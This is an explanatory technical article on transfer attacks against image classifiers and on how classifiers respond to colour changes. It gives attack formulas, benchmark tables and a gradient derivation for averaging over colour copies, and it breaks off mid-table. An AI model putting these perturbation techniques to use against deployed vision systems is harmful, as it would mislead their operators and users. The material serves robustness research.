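# Colour invariance of image classifiers and the transfer attacks that use it

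## Background: how transfer attacks on image classifiers work

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a label such as "ostrich". An adversarial image is an ordinary image with a small, deliberately chosen change, called a perturbation, that makes the classifier return a wrong label while a person notices little or nothing.

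Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described and named the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that images made to fool one network often fool others. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, images made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with layers of 100 units in 20.3% of cases, while random noise of larger average size never did. The rate in the opposite direction was only 6.6%, so transfer between two models need not be symmetric.

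### The attacker, the budget and the score

In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target model and works instead on a surrogate, a model whose structure and weights are fully known. The attacker can therefore compute how the surrogate's output responds to a change in any pixel, and can finish the image without any prior contact with the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred such attacks, distinguishes this setting from other "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker sends images to the target and learns from the scores or labels it returns. The attacks that matter here are mostly untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as a success.

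Without some limit on the perturbation the task would be trivial, since one could paste in a different picture. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), on the largest change to any single colour value:

$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^{adv}$ is the adversarial one, and the double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest absolute difference over all pixels and channels. With ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, an attack can change all 268,203 red, green and blue values in a 299 by 299 pixel image at once, each by up to 16 in either direction, about 6% of the range.

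That number partly explains why small changes are enough. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a purely linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. If each input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input's change stays the same. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to hold roughly, and took the success of their very simple attack as evidence.

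The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that the target misclassifies, including any it would have misclassified without the attack. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, avoided this problem by testing only on images that all their models classified correctly. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a related figure, the fooling rate, which counts only images that fooled the surrogate. The two figures are nearly equal for an attack that almost always fools its surrogate, but can differ for a weaker one.

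### From FGSM to MI-FGSM

All the attacks in this family work by increasing the surrogate's loss. The loss $J(x, y)$ is large when the model gives little probability to the true label $y$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x J(x, y)$, has one entry for each colour value in the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker uses this gradient to change the image while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss.

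The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does so in a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero), so almost every colour value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

One large step relies on the gradient at the original image staying accurate all the way to the edge of the budget, which it generally does not. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ small steps of size α (alpha) and computes a new gradient after each:

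$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

The subscript $t$ counts the steps, and the clipping operation returns any colour value that has moved outside the budget to within it. If α = ε/T, no value can move outside the budget, so clipping is unnecessary. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that the closely related attack PGD does need clipping, because it starts at a random point near the image and does not derive its step size from the budget.

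MI-FGSM, the contribution of Dong and colleagues, adds momentum. The attack keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

$$g_0 = 0, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it puts gradients from different steps on a common scale, since their size varies a good deal. The decay factor μ (mu) sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. Setting μ to 0 keeps none of it, which gives I-FGSM again, while setting μ to 1 counts all earlier gradients in full.

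Suppose the normalised gradient for one colour value is +3, +1 and −2, in some small unit, over three steps. I-FGSM moves the value up twice and then down, so it ends one step above where it began. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 uses the running totals 3, 4 and 2, which are all positive, so it moves the value up three times.

The usual settings on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, are ε = 16, T = 10, α = 1.6 and μ = 1.0, with pixel values from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the budget is 16/255 and the step is 1.6/255. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) uses these values, as do many other papers, but not all do, and success rates from papers with different budgets are not directly comparable.

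### Why a perturbation that fools the surrogate may fail elsewhere

Taking more steps makes an attack more successful against the surrogate but, without momentum, less successful against other models. Dong and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the unseen model. FGSM, which takes one step, had a success rate of 72.3% on the surrogate and 28.2% on the unseen model. I-FGSM, which takes several steps, reached 100% on the surrogate but only 22.8% on the unseen model. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, also reached 100% on the surrogate and raised the rate on the unseen model to 48.8%.

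Dong and colleagues' explanation is that different models learn similar but not identical decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where the predicted label changes. Around a given image, the surrogate has pockets of high loss that other models lack. I-FGSM follows the steepest current gradient at each step, so it easily ends in one of these pockets, and the finished perturbation then fits details peculiar to the surrogate. Momentum steadies the direction of travel and helps the attack get past such pockets. Dong and colleagues measured this steadiness and found that successive perturbations point in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM. They also note that steadier steps may help simply by producing a larger overall perturbation within the same budget (as in the example above, where the value travels three steps instead of one). Their experiment does not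 distinguish between these two explanations.

The first explanation resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a model learns the accidents of its training data and then does badly on new data. Wang and He, following Lin and colleagues, compare the image under attack with the model's weights, the surrogate with the training set, and transfer to an unseen model with generalisation. On this view, an attack on one surrogate resembles training on one example, so we should expect it to overfit.

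The comparison with overfitting also suggests remedies, because a better optimiser and more data usually reduce overfitting. Momentum improves the optimiser. Using several surrogates at once is like adding data, and the analogy holds up well here. When Dong and colleagues used MI-FGSM to attack Inception-v3 from each of three surrogates separately, the highest success rate was 69.8%. Using all three together raised it to 87.9%.

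Good surrogates are not always available, though, and each one adds computation. People who train classifiers face a similar shortage of data, and they make up for it with data augmentation, which means cropping, resizing or recolouring the training images in ways that leave the correct label unchanged. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2018) applied this idea to attacks. If the perturbation also has to work on altered versions of the image, it should depend less on the surrogate's quirks at the exact original image. This is less effective than adding a second model, because every altered version still passes through the same network, and any quirk that persists across the alterations will still affect the perturbation.

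### Resizing, padding and translation

The diverse inputs method (DIM) of Xie and colleagues randomly alters the image before each gradient computation. With a set probability, 0.5 in their experiments, it resizes the image from 299 pixels a side to a random size below 330, then randomly pads it with zeros to 330 pixels a side. Otherwise, it leaves the image unchanged.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the translation-invariant method (TIM), which seeks one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. The method assumes that a small shift barely alters the surrogate's gradient. If so, smoothing the gradient of the unshifted image with a fixed kernel gives nearly the same result as averaging the gradients of all the copies. For shifts of up to seven pixels each way,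 this takes one gradient computation instead of 225.

TIM relies on classifiers being invariant to shifts of the image, and the colour attacks rely on a similar assumption. The TIM paper tested this invariance only indirectly. It plotted the loss, averaged over 1,000 images, against the size of the shift and found that it was smooth, but TIM's shortcut also needs the gradients to agree.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on that surrogate and on four unseen models: two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and Inception-v3) and two vision transformers (ViT and Swin), which process an image as a sequence of patches. DIM and TIM run on top of MI-FGSM.

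| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| TIM | 97.8 | 57.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 | 19.0 |

As in earlier experiments, I-FGSM transfers worst. MI-FGSM still beats plain FGSM, but by less than in the 2017 experiments, with a lead of only about three points on VGG-16. Transfer from a convolutional surrogate is much harder to a transformer than to another convolutional network. DIM improves transfer to every unseen model in the table. TIM adds almost nothing on three of them and loses nine points on Swin, but it was designed for defended targets, so these results are weaker evidence against it than they seem.

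### Three kinds of target

A normally trained model learns from ordinary images only. An adversarially trained model also learns from adversarial images with their correct labels. In a variant called ensemble adversarial training, some of those adversarial images are made using other models. A model protected by an input transformation receives each image only after processing meant to destroy the perturbation, such as JPEG compression, random resizing or a denoising network.

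### Colour spaces and colour transformations

DIM and TIM move pixels, while a colour transformation changes only their values. These changes are easiest to describe in a suitable coordinate system for colour.

Image files and classifiers mostly use RGB, in which each pixel has a red, a green and a blue number from 0 to 255. The budget ε applies to these numbers. HSV describes the same pixel by hue, saturation and value. Value (V) is the largest of the three RGB numbers. Saturation (S) is the difference between the largest and the smallest, divided by the largest, so it is 0 for any grey and 1 for a pure colour. Hue (H) is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°.

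A third family of spaces separates luminance, the lightness of a pixel as the eye weighs it, from chroma, the two numbers that record how far the colour departs from grey. A common formula for the luminance is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

and the chroma values are scaled versions of $B - Y$ and $R - Y$. JPEG files normally store images in this form, and a greyscale picture is what remains when one keeps $Y$ and discards the chroma.

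The next table follows one orange-brown pixel through the main colour transformations.

| Transformation | R, G, B | Hue | Saturation | Value | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 100, 50 | 20° | 0.75 | 200 | 124 |
| Brightness halved | 100, 50, 25 | 20° | 0.75 | 100 | 62 |
| Contrast halved, around a mean grey of 128 | 164, 114, 89 | 20° | 0.46 | 164 | 126 |
| Saturation halved in HSV | 200, 150, 125 | 20° | 0.38 | 200 | 162 |
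| Saturation halved by mixing with grey | 162, 112, 87 | 20° | 0.46 | 162 | 124 |
| Hue turned by 120° | 50, 200, 100 | 140° | 0.75 | 200 | 144 |
| Red channel halved | 100, 100, 50 | 60° | 0.50 | 100 | 94 |
| Greyscale | 124, 124, 124 | none | 0 | 124 | 124 |

Changing an image's brightness alters only its value and luminance. Lin and colleagues' attack does this by dividing all pixel values by powers of two to make scaled copies. Changing the contrast moves every pixel towards or away from the image's average grey, which also alters saturation. Changing the weight of a single colour channel alters hue, saturation, value and luminance together.

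Changing saturation can mean two different operations. Scaling S in HSV keeps the value fixed but makes this pixel look much lighter. Mixing the image with its own greyscale version, as common image libraries do, keeps the luminance fixed but lowers the value. Rotating the hue in HSV preserves S and V exactly, but the luminance here rises from 124 to 144 because green has more weight than red in the formula. If a classifier changes its answer after such a rotation, the cause may be the new hue or the change in luminance.

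## How far image classifiers are invariant to colour changes

A classifier can be "invariant to colour" in at least three senses, and evidence for one need not support the others. Below, $f(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to image $x$, and $c$ is a colour transformation.

### Three senses of colour invariance

Typical-label invariance means that the label usually survives a colour change drawn at random from some distribution $D$, such as brightness factors between 0.5 and 1.5:

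$$\Pr_{x,\;c \sim D}\,[\,f(c(x)) = f(x)\,] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here δ (delta) is a small share of cases in which the label changes. Loss invariance means that the loss for the true label $y$ stays nearly the same, to within some small average difference τ (tau):

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;c \sim D}\,\big|\,J(c(x), y) - J(x, y)\,\big| \le \tau$$

Worst-case invariance means that the label survives every colour change in a set $C$, including any that an adversary finds by searching:

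$$\Pr_{x}\,[\,f(c(x)) = f(x) \text{ for every } c \in C\,] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Transfer attacks that use colour copies treat each copy as another example of the same class, so they need the loss to be approximately invariant to the colour change. If the loss were exactly the same for every image and its copy, both would give the same gradient and the copy would add nothing.

A colour change can alter a classifier's loss substantially without changing the predicted label. For example, if the probability of the true label drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the loss rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.51. The predicted label can also change when the loss hardly does, as when the probability of the true label falls from 0.50 to 0.48 and that of another label rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

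The gap between typical and worst-case invariance can be much larger. Suppose that, for every image, 1% of the colour changes in $C$ alter the classifier's label. A random change then leaves the label unchanged 99% of the time, but an adversary who tries 1,000 random changes will almost certainly find one that alters it.

### Accuracy under ordinary colour changes

*Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (De and Pedersen, 2021) has the broadest measurements for ImageNet classifiers. De and Pedersen distorted each of 49,101 colour photographs from the ImageNet validation set in 15 ways, using one strength per distortion. Some distortions were mild, such as reducing the image to 64 colours. Others removed a component by setting the hue, the saturation, or one or two of the RGB channels to zero. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for some of the networks and distortions.

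| Network | Original | 64 colours | Saturation zero | Hue zero | Red removed | Only blue left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7 | 54.7 | 32.6 | 35.6 | 12.8 | 0.9 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 47.5 | 9.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | 68.5 | 58.9 | 65.7 | 52.6 | 22.6 |
| ResNet | 78.3 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 18.6 |
| DenseNet | 77.1 | 75.3 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 60.7 | 18.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 63.3 | 18.0 |
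| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 61.6 |

Most of these networks lose between 5 and 15 points when all colour is removed, though AlexNet, the oldest of them, loses 24. Part of the loss may come from a change in lightness, because setting saturation to zero in HSV would turn the orange-brown pixel from the earlier table into a grey of 200 instead of 124.

Accuracy is lowest on images with only the blue channel left. They are also very dark, because blue contributes only 11% of a grey pixel's luminance. De and Pedersen found that the networks mostly classified them as jellyfish and other underwater subjects, or as night scenes. But darkness alone cannot explain the effect of colour casts in general. Green-only images keep about twice as much luminance as red-only ones, yet ResNet's accuracy is almost the same on both (44.4% and 43.3%).

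EfficientNet-B7 is much less sensitive to colour changes than B0, the smallest model in the same family. B7 is a larger network and takes higher-resolution images, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of resolution.

These figures are accuracies, so they give only a lower bound on how often the predicted label changes. When ResNet's accuracy falls from 78.3% to 67.4%, the predicted label must have changed on at least 10.9% of the images. The true share may be higher, because some images may have moved from one wrong label to another, or from a wrong label to the right one.

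*Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu and Shi, 2022) gives a better idea of which colour changes are harmless. Hu and Shi blended 50,000 ImageNet images with each of 27 flat colours at a transparency setting of 0.4, producing 1.35 million images. They used every combination of 0, 127 and 255 in the three colour channels. Blending with black, grey or white mainly alters brightness and contrast, while blending with a pure colour adds a colour cast.

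| Colour blended in | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Black | 82.7 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Grey | 81.9 | 74.9 | 60.6 |
| White | 79.4 | 73.9 | 52.4 |
| Blue | 65.0 | 65.4 | 22.5 |
| Red | 62.8 | 67.0 | 24.6 |
| Green | 51.7 | 66.4 | 11.6 |
| Magenta | 49.3 | 67.3 | 12.1 |

ResNet-50 loses at most about 6 points with a neutral colour and more than 20 with any of the four pure colours. Hu and Shi suggest that green is especially harmful because the training set contains too many green pictures. They did not test this explanation, and magenta, which contains no green, harms ResNet-50 and VGG-19 more than green does.

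A second table in the same paper, which compares ResNets of different depths, gives ResNet-50 the same accuracy on the original images but much lower accuracies with black (72.0%) and white (64.1%) than those above. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in both tables the neutral colours reduce accuracy less than any pure colour at full strength.

Hu and Shi's figures suggest that deeper ResNets are more robust to colour changes. With green blended in, ResNet-18 keeps 55% of its original accuracy and ResNet-152 keeps 70%. This agrees with De and Pedersen's finding that larger networks cope better. Hu and Shi, however, conclude that deeper ResNets are no more robust, because their accuracy falls in proportion.

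Mixing the channels at random is a harsher test. Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced each channel with a random mixture of all three. The new red channel, for instance, is

$$R' = s \cdot \frac{\alpha_r R + \alpha_g G + \alpha_b B}{3} + b$$

and the new green and blue channels have the same form with their own weights. Each weight is a random number between 0 and 1, and every pixel in an image gets the same set of weights. The scale $s$ and the offset $b$ adjust the overall appearance.

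Although it is called an attack, the method does not search for weights that fool the model, so it measures typical behaviour. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32×32-pixel images, VGG16's average accuracy fell from 93.6% to 75.9%, and DenseNet121's fell from 92.7% to 56.5%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images, ResNet101's average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 26.7%.

Those larger losses on TinyImageNet come partly from reduced contrast. The mixing used a scale of 1 and an offset of 30 on TinyImageNet, which roughly halved the contrast. On CIFAR-10 the scale was 2, which keeps the average brightness of a grey pixel unchanged.

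Accuracy can also vary widely from one colour change to another, which a single average doesn't show. When Kantipudi and colleagues tested VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with 30 different sets of weights, applying each to the whole test set, its accuracy ranged from 53.6% to 88.3%. Knowing only that a colour change is random is therefore not enough to judge how much invariance to expect.

All of these experiments measured accuracy, but attacks that use colour-changed copies of an image need the loss to stay stable. For geometric shifts, Dong, Pang and colleagues plotted the loss against the size of the shift. *Random Transformation of Image Brightness for Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a transfer attack that randomly darkens the image. It instead justifies the darkening by analogy with data augmentation, as a way to prevent overfitting to the surrogate. That is a reasonable motive, but plotting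 the loss against the strength of the darkening would give more direct evidence. The accuracy results make loss invariance plausible for moderate changes in brightness and contrast, and much less plausible for strong colour casts.

### Searching for a colour that fails

Worst-case invariance is far weaker. Hosseini and Poovendran, in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), looked for colour changes that would fool a classifier while a person could still recognise the object. They worked in HSV and moved every pixel's hue and saturation by the same two amounts, $\delta_H$ and $\delta_S$:

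$$H' = (H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad S' = \mathrm{clip}(S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad V' = V$$

Hue here runs from 0 to 1 around the colour wheel, so a value that passes 1 starts again from 0. Saturation does not wrap round, so the clipping keeps it between 0 and 1.

The search needs no gradients. It tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts for each image and stops at the first pair that produces a wrong label. The hue shift can take any value from the start. The saturation shift begins at zero and its permitted range widens with each try, which favours images with natural-looking saturation.

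On CIFAR-10, one random hue shift fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of images. Up to 1,000 tries reduced its accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The network therefore looks fairly invariant to a single random hue shift but hardly invariant at all to the worst shift in the search.

An adversarially trained model did little better, with accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4% (the paper's introduction gives 8.6%). Adversarial training prepares a model for small changes to individual colour values, but a hue shift can cause large changes. The 120° turn in the earlier table moved the orange-brown pixel's red value from 200 to 50, a change of 150, which is roughly nine times the usual budget of 16.

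Adversarial training may increase a model's dependence on colour. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images reduced to their average colour. Adversarially trained networks classified these images better than normally trained ones. They also lost more accuracy on average under colour transformations, and the drop varied more from one colour to another.

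Hosseini and Poovendran keep V fixed because they regard it as carrying the object's structure. But a hue shift still changes luminance, as the earlier table showed, and can even reverse which parts of an image are lighter. Pure red has a luminance of 76 and pure green 150, so a red object on a green background is darker than its surroundings. Shifting the hue by 120° makes the object green and the background blue, which has a luminance of only 29, so the object is now lighter than its surroundings. Some of the failures may therefore come from changes in the pattern of light and dark, which might also affect a classifier that relied only on shape.

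The results also hold for images larger than CIFAR-10's. In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of search on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The search raised ResNet-18's error rate from 16.1% to 93.4% and Inception-v3's from 19.2% to 78.2%.

The adversary does not need to change the colours wildly either. ReColorAdv, an attack introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), limits how far any colour can move and penalises changing similar colours differently. It applies a single function to every pixel, so pixels of the same colour always receive the same new colour. It defines the function at a grid of points in colour space, interpolates between them, and uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the values at the grid points. The attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 to 3.0%.

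### Recolouring the image itself

ReColorAdv, the hue search and Yuan and colleagues' Natural Color Fool all use the recoloured image as the final adversarial image. Natural Color Fool aims for colours that look realistic and also fool models the attacker has never seen. It does not limit how much the pixels can change, and it draws its colours from a library of 20 realistic colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object and surface, such as cars and mountains.

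The attack first divides the image into labelled regions and picks a distribution for each region at random. It then combines these, weighted by area, into one target distribution for the whole image, and recolours the image with a linear map:

$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the image's average colour, $\mu_H$ is the target's average colour, and $T$ is a 3 by 3 matrix that makes the image's spread of colours match the target's. The calculation is done in CIELAB, a colour space where equal distances match equal visible differences more closely than in RGB.

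The attack uses the surrogate to help choose the colours. It samples 50 target distributions, keeps the one that best fools the surrogate, and then uses 15 steps of MI-FGSM to adjust the nine entries of $T$, none by more than 0.2. It repeats the whole procedure ten times and keeps the best result. An ordinary transfer attack uses the gradient to adjust hundreds of thousands of numbers instead of nine.

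With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, VGG-19 misclassified 72.1% of the finished images, compared with 11.4% of the originals. ResNet-50 misclassified 66.7% (7.5% of the originals), and DeiT-S, a vision transformer, misclassified 32.8% (5.8% of the originals).

The large colour change seems to matter more than the fine adjustment. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, removing the colour library, which left the attack only small adjustments to the original colours, cut its success rate on VGG-19 from about 58% to 18.6%. Attacks that stay closer to the original colours also transfer less well. From ResNet-18 to VGG-19, Hosseini and Poovendran's random search, which shifts colours much more, had a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 39.9% for ReColorAdv and 26.0% for the colour-filter attack in *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and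 Larson, 2020), which optimises a small set of filter parameters.

Recolouring attacks and attacks on colour copies depend on opposite properties. A recolouring attack succeeds where a model is not invariant to colour, and it transfers when several models fail on the same colours. An attack on colour copies needs the surrogate to keep classifying the copies as the same object. It uses the copies only to compute gradients, so the finished image keeps its original colours apart from the small perturbation.

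### Where partial invariance comes from

Training on colour-altered images can make classifiers much less sensitive to colour changes. Hosseini and Poovendran trained another VGG16 on both original and colour-shifted images. Its accuracy in the worst-case search was 69.1%, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary VGG16, but its accuracy on normal images fell from 93.6% to 89.9%. When Kantipudi and colleagues added channel-mixed images to the training set, VGG16's accuracy on mixed CIFAR-10 images rose from 75.9% to 90.9%. ResNet101's accuracy on mixed TinyImageNet images rose from 26.7% to 51.8%, about 8 points below its accuracy on normal images.

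Varying one property in training need not make a model ignore the others. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) shows this for SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The training images varied widely in brightness, sharpness, contrast and saturation but kept their hue. On a task that depended on colour, the robot succeeded 88.8% of the time under a spotlight attack. When brightness and saturation varied less in training, it succeeded 45.0% of the time. In normal lighting the robot never picked up an object of the wrong colour, so it had learned to tolerate changes in light and could still tell hues apart.

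Training that does not alter colour directly can also make a classifier somewhat more robust to colour changes. De and Pedersen tested a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which combines several altered versions of each image and, by their account, leaves out colour and contrast changes. It did better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on their colour-distorted images.

Training probably also explains much of the difference between vision transformers. Yuan and colleagues tested other models on the images that the hue and saturation search had produced against ResNet-18. The error rate rose from 13.3% to 44.5% for ViT-S, but only from 5.8% to 22.2% for DeiT-S, which has nearly the same architecture and differs mainly in its training. The error rate of the convolutional ResNet-50 fell between the two, rising from 7.5% to 37.0%, so being a transformer does not by itself determine how well a model copes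 with colour changes.

Ordinary photographs show the same kind of object in sun and shade, and overexposed and underexposed, so a classifier sees many brightness and contrast levels under one label even without deliberate augmentation. It sees far fewer objects in unusual hues, such as green flamingos. This fits Hu and Shi's finding that neutral colours do much less harm than pure ones.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a very large collection of images and captions, shows a similar pattern. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) examines the embeddings of the transformer version ViT-B/32, which are the lists of numbers that represent images. Changes in brightness and contrast moved the embeddings very little, while random colour jitter moved them more. Neither experiment isolates natural lighting as the cause, and the label can change even when the embedding moves only slightly.

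Classifiers can also rely on shape and texture, because a colour transformation usually preserves most edges and surface patterns. These cues are often sufficient: ResNet still classified 67.4% of De and Pedersen's images correctly with no colour. They are less useful when two classes have similar outlines. In one of Kantipudi and colleagues' examples, the network recognised a chimpanzee with 96% confidence in its original colours but took it for a gorilla after channel mixing.

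Some classes therefore depend on colour much more than others. De and Pedersen cite earlier experiments by Buhrmester and colleagues in which classifying deer, foxes, rabbits, beavers, deserts and other landscapes depended heavily on colour. Colour can also bias a network towards the wrong class. When De and Pedersen set every hue to red, the networks favoured labels such as "meat market", "pomegranate" and "red wine".

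Fruit shows this dependence on colour particularly clearly, even when a model has been pretrained on a huge collection of images. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tests a convolutional version of CLIP on 37 classes, mostly by matching images to class names without extra training. Its accuracy was 81.0% on an ordinary test set and 51.3% on 6,050 web images gathered with phrases such as "green apple" and "purple lemon". The model's prediction for a yellow aubergine, for example, shifted towards "lemon". The two sets contain different photographs, so the 30-point drop may be partly due to unusual pictures rather than unusual colours. Adding descriptions of visual attributes to the class names raised accuracy on the oddly coloured fruit by only about 4 points.

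## The attack objective: averaging gradients over colour copies

The simplest colour copy is a darkened one. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2020) found that darkening photographs hardly changed the average loss of four ImageNet classifiers. They used this to get some of the benefit of several surrogate models from a single one.

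### One surrogate in place of many

Lin and colleagues call a transformation $T$ loss-preserving if it leaves a classifier's loss nearly the same for any image. This is the loss invariance of the previous section, except that they do not specify how close the two losses must be. Placing $T$ in front of the classifier $f$ gives $f'(x) = f(T(x))$, which also maps an image to a label. They treat $f'$ as a new model and call the procedure model augmentation. The new model has nearly the same loss as $f$ on the original image, but its gradient there generally differs. An attacker can therefore derive several surrogates from one model without further training.

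Their scale-invariant method (SIM) uses the copies $x/2^i$ for $i$ from 0 to 4, so the surrogate receives the image at full, half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth strength. Each copy is darker than the last but the same size, despite the method's name. In the fifth copy, the orange-brown pixel (200, 100, 50) becomes (12.5, 6.25, 3.125). The copies darken this way only if zero means black. In a program that stores colours from −1 to 1, the same division moves every pixel towards mid-grey, which lowers contrast.

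To test the invariance, Lin and colleagues multiplied 1,000 ImageNet images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and plotted each network's average loss. The curves stayed smooth and nearly level from 0.1 to 1.3. Unlike the accuracy experiments, this test measures the loss directly, though an average can hide changes in opposite directions on individual images. The test also used clean photographs, while the attack darkens images that it has already perturbed, and the attack's fifth copy has a factor of 0.0625, below the lowest factor tested.

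Lin and colleagues do not know why the invariance holds, but suggest it may come from batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. That seems doubtful, because after training it normally rescales by stored averages rather than the current image's, so it would not undo the darkening. Part of the explanation may be simpler. In a network made only of convolutions, pooling and ReLU units (which pass positive values and turn negative ones into zero), with no constant terms, halving the pixel values halves every class score. The network becomes less confident, but the ranking of the classes, and hence the label, stays the same. Real networks do have constant terms, so this argument does not fully apply to them.

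Lin and colleagues greatly improved transfer by adding the copies to NI-FGSM, a variant of MI-FGSM that computes each gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would move the image. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rate rose from 52.6% to 76.0% on Inception-v4, from 51.4% to 73.3% on Inception-ResNet-v2 and from 41.0% to 67.6% on ResNet-101. Each step needed five gradients instead of one, so the attack took about five times as much computation.

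### The general objective and its gradient

Other attacks replace the division with changes of saturation, hue or channel weights, but the objective has the same form. For $N$ colour transformations $c_1, \dots, c_N$, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ (delta) that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(c_i(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

The budget applies only to δ. A colour copy may differ from the original by far more than 16, since the target model never receives the copy.

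The gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients, so the attack needs only one change to MI-FGSM. At each step, it makes $N$ colour copies of the current adversarial image, computes a gradient for each, and replaces the single gradient with their mean. The momentum and the sign step are unchanged.

Each of these gradients has to describe the uncopied image, because that is the image the attack will change. Let $p$ be one pixel's red, green and blue values as a column, and suppose the colour transformation is linear, so that the copy's pixel is $z = Mp$ for some 3 by 3 matrix $M$. Let $h$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. A small change $dp$ in the original pixel changes the copy by $M\,dp$, and the loss by

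$$dJ = h^\top M\, dp = (M^\top h)^\top dp$$

The gradient for the original pixel is therefore $M^\top h$. Adding a constant colour to the copy would not alter this.

Reducing saturation by mixing the image with its greyscale version is the most interesting case. With saturation factor $s$, luminance weights $w = (0.299, 0.587, 0.114)$ and a column $\mathbf{1}$ of three ones,

$$z = s\,p + (1-s)(w^\top p)\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad M = sI + (1-s)\,\mathbf{1}w^\top$$

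$$M^\top h = s\,h + (1-s)\,w\,(h_R + h_G + h_B)$$

A full greyscale copy has $s = 0$, which leaves only $w$ times the sum of the three gradients. All three luminance weights are positive, so the result has the same sign in red, green and blue. A colour change that keeps luminance the same does not affect the greyscale copy, so the copy's gradient gives no information about such changes.

The same rule covers the other common transformations.

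| Colour transformation | Pixel in the copy | Gradient for the original pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness times $k$ | $kR,\; kG,\; kB$ | $k h_R,\; k h_G,\; k h_B$ |
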